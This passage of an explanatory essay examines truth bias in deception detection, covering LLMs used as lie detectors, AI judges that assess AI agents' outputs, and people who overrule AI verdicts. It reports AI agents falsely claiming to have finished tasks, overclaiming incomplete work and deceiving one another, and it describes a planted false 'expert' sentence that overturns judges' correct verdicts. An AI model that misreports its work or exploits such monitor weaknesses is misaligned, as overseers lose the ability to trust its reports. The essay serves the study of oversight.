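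Overall, the models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of statements honest, which is close to Bond and DePaulo's averages for people. But the bias varied greatly with the theory in the models' instructions. Models given truth-default theory called 88.1% of statements honest, while those given the verifiability approach, which says that honest people offer details that someone could check, called only 32.2% honest.

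The hotel reviews show the effect most clearly because they were evenly split between real and fake. The table gives the results without the extra passages, and the last column is calculated from T and L. According to the leakage theory, hidden emotions show in a liar's behaviour. According to "details and complications", honest accounts are more detailed and less tidy.

| Theory in the instructions | T | L | Accuracy | d′ |
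|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | 0.998 | 0.04 | 52% | 1.0 |
| Ekman's leakage theory | 0.96 | 0.30 | 63% | 1.2 |
| Verifiability approach | 0.79 | 0.65 | 72% | 1.2 |
| Details and complications | 0.71 | 0.70 | 71% | 1.1 |

The models separated real from fake reviews about equally well under all four theories, but the share of fakes they caught ranged from 4% to 70%. A poor threshold lowers people's accuracy only slightly because their d′ is tiny. It lowered the models' accuracy by up to 20 percentage points because the truth-default instruction led them not to use useful information they had picked up.

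The ranking reversed for a set of interviews in which students denied cheating and 16% were lying. The truth-default models were right 74% of the time and the verifiability models 32%. T + L − 1 was within about one percentage point of zero for both, so neither could tell liars from honest students. The truth-default models scored higher only because most of the students were honest, and a judge who believed every denial would have scored 84%. Across all five collections, 59% of the statements were honest, so always answering "honest" would have beaten the average accuracy of every theory.

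Models called 88.0% of statements honest when given passages about truth-default theory and 88.2% without them, so the truth bias must have come from the short summary in the instructions. Passages about the verifiability approach, however, made the models more lie-biased in four of the five collections. Every run included some theory, so the study can't show how much each instruction changed the models' verdicts compared with no theory at all.

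Velutharambath and colleagues found a similar effect from a much smaller change. With a simple prompt, the language models they tested called most texts truthful, and larger models were no less biased. Asking the models to reason step by step biased them towards "deceptive" instead, but did not reliably improve their performance.

The truth bias of an AI judge depends on the model, the prompt and the material. Operators have more control over it than a manager has over human reviewers, because one sentence in the prompt can move the threshold a long way. But they have to measure T and L again after rewriting the prompt. In an experiment reported in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, the same model's measured deception rate was 23.5% when the judge's prompt offered two labels and 30.0% when it offered three.

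### AI judges of AI outputs

Except in that last experiment, the AI models in these studies judged statements written or spoken by people, and most of those models are now old. An AI output often comes with a record of what the system did, which should make it easier to judge. A few studies from 2026 have tested whether it does.

*Confidently Deceptive* compares its AI monitor with human annotators and gives the figures needed to calculate both kinds of accuracy. If the majority human label is treated as correct, the monitor had a T of 0.886 and an L of 0.889. These figures show no sign of truth bias, and the monitor's discrimination of 0.78 is nearly ten times the average person's. However, the comparison leaves out the responses that annotators found unclear, and the annotators could have made some of the same mistakes as the monitor. The monitor's precision was 94%, partly because about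 two thirds of the sample was deceptive. With the same T and L, its precision would be about 1.5% if one output in 500 were deceptive.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read simulated customer-service conversations and decided whether the AI agent had finished the job. A database recorded what the agent had actually done, which provided a better standard of truth than human opinion. In a "false success", the agent told the customer that it had completed a task, such as issuing a refund, but the database showed that it had not.

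The judges did badly. Given a random false success and a random real one, the best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and the average person would get about 56% when judging human lies. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

Advani traced the errors to confident language. The judges treated a closing message such as "your refund has been processed" as evidence that the refund had gone through. Sonnet 4.5 did better when he deleted the closing message, much as the participants in Bond's experiment did better when they could not see the speakers. The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. Levine, Kim and Blair found a similar pattern in how people judge confessions and denials.

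A simple program that counted words and phrases did much better than the AI judges in Advani's tests. When each method flagged 10% of conversations, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the comparison favors the program, because Advani's precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of its test set and 45% of the judge's. If so, the judge could have caught at most about a fifth of the false successes in its set by flagging 10% of conversations.

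Converting the results to T and L removes the problem. The program had a T of about 0.95 and an L of 0.72, while the judge had a T of about 0.92 and an L of 0.13, so the program was still much better. But it had been trained on labelled examples of similar conversations. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it lost most of its advantage over the best judge.

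Other results are more favourable to AI judges. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used one to find cases where agents reached the right result by breaking the rules. When people checked a random sample of 150 of its assessments, they confirmed 89.3%, and they confirmed 92% to 95% of the rule-breaking successes it reported. Its reports of rule-breaking were therefore usually right on a set where rule-breaking was common, but these figures don't measure how many violations it missed. Checking an agent's actions against written rules may also be easier than deciding whether to believe its account of them.

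The most worrying result is that a single false sentence can mislead even judges that can check the facts themselves. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) gave four models an agent's full log and tools to inspect its work, for example by running tests or querying a database. Adding a false sentence to the prompt, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges had got right without it.

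In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. Both models were more likely to defer when they had investigated for longer. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one correct verdict in ten.

False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success in four of the five sets of tasks. The verdicts were about the agent's success, not its honesty, but a developer who asks an AI judge about deceit could easily plant the same kind of suspicion. In a related test, Brown and colleagues found that telling the judge an error was present affected it much more than asking it to check for one. "Check whether the log contains a test run" is therefore a safer instruction than "this agent probably skipped the tests".

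A prompt can also make AI models too trusting. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that AI agents detected less of one another's deceit when trust was higher, regardless of which model scored their exchanges.

Asking the same judge several times won't solve these problems. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 774 incomplete pieces of work eight times each to decide whether the agent had admitted the gap or claimed to have covered everything. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. This suggests there was little random error, but a biased judge can give the same wrong answer eight times. Brown and colleagues used the majority of three verdicts, and the false sentence still changed the result.

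### When people overrule the AI judge

Many organisations want a person to make the final decision, especially when the verdict could harm someone. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested how well this works. They showed 373 people short written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from a lie detector the researchers had invented. They told some participants that the detector was right 89% of the time, and others 54%.

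Participants saw the detector's verdict and confidence on a slider and gave their own verdict on an identical one. On average, they placed their verdict 19 points out of 100 closer to "truthful" than the detector's when it rated something "deceptive", but only about 5 points closer to "deceptive" when it rated something "truthful". The gap for "deceptive" verdicts grew with the detector's confidence.

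Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations. They suggest that participants overestimated their own ability to spot lies, and that the truth default and the social cost of a false accusation made them cautious. In line with the first explanation, participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed from its verdicts more. But the slider could produce part of this pattern, because a confident accusation is near one end of it. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered near the middle would also be further from its confident verdicts than from its hesitant ones.

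The loss of accuracy doesn't depend on that interpretation. Given one honest and one deceptive account chosen at random, the better detector would rank them correctly 90% of the time, but participants who saw its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time. That is a drop in d′ from about 1.8 to 1.0. Participants with the worse detector did no better than it did, apart from a small difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same outcome, in which a program was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust its verdicts.

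Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception* reports another experiment, in which people were more likely to accuse someone of lying when an AI had done so first, although only a third chose to consult the AI. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can accuse more often than they would alone and still accuse less often than the AI recommends.

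This means that when a company has a person review the outputs its monitor flags, the reviewer may dismiss some of the deceptions the monitor caught. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 1,680 deceptive outputs and 9,980 honest ones in a million. If a reviewer dismissed a third of these flags regardless of whether they were right, the number of deceptions caught would fall to 1,120, and still only 14% of the remaining flags would be correct.

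Some reluctance to accept a flag is sensible when most flags are false, but most were not false in Loconte's experiment. The participants also had nothing to check, because they saw only an account of a stranger's car accident and a number from a machine. Nobody had money or reputation at stake. A reviewer of a coding agent can open the log, so she can have much better reasons than they did for dismissing a flag.

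Replacing her with a second AI judge could produce the opposite mistake. Brown and colleagues' judges deferred to an earlier verdict even after finding evidence against it, so a second judge that sees the monitor's accusation may repeat it even when it is wrong. The company could avoid this by giving the second judge the output and the log without the monitor's verdict.

Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that combining people with AI tends to help on tasks where people alone do better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone does better. A good AI usually does better than people who judge honesty from text alone. Whether a reviewer who has the log does better than the AI depends on how well she can read it, and nobody has yet run Loconte's experiment with reviewers who could check the statements they were judging.
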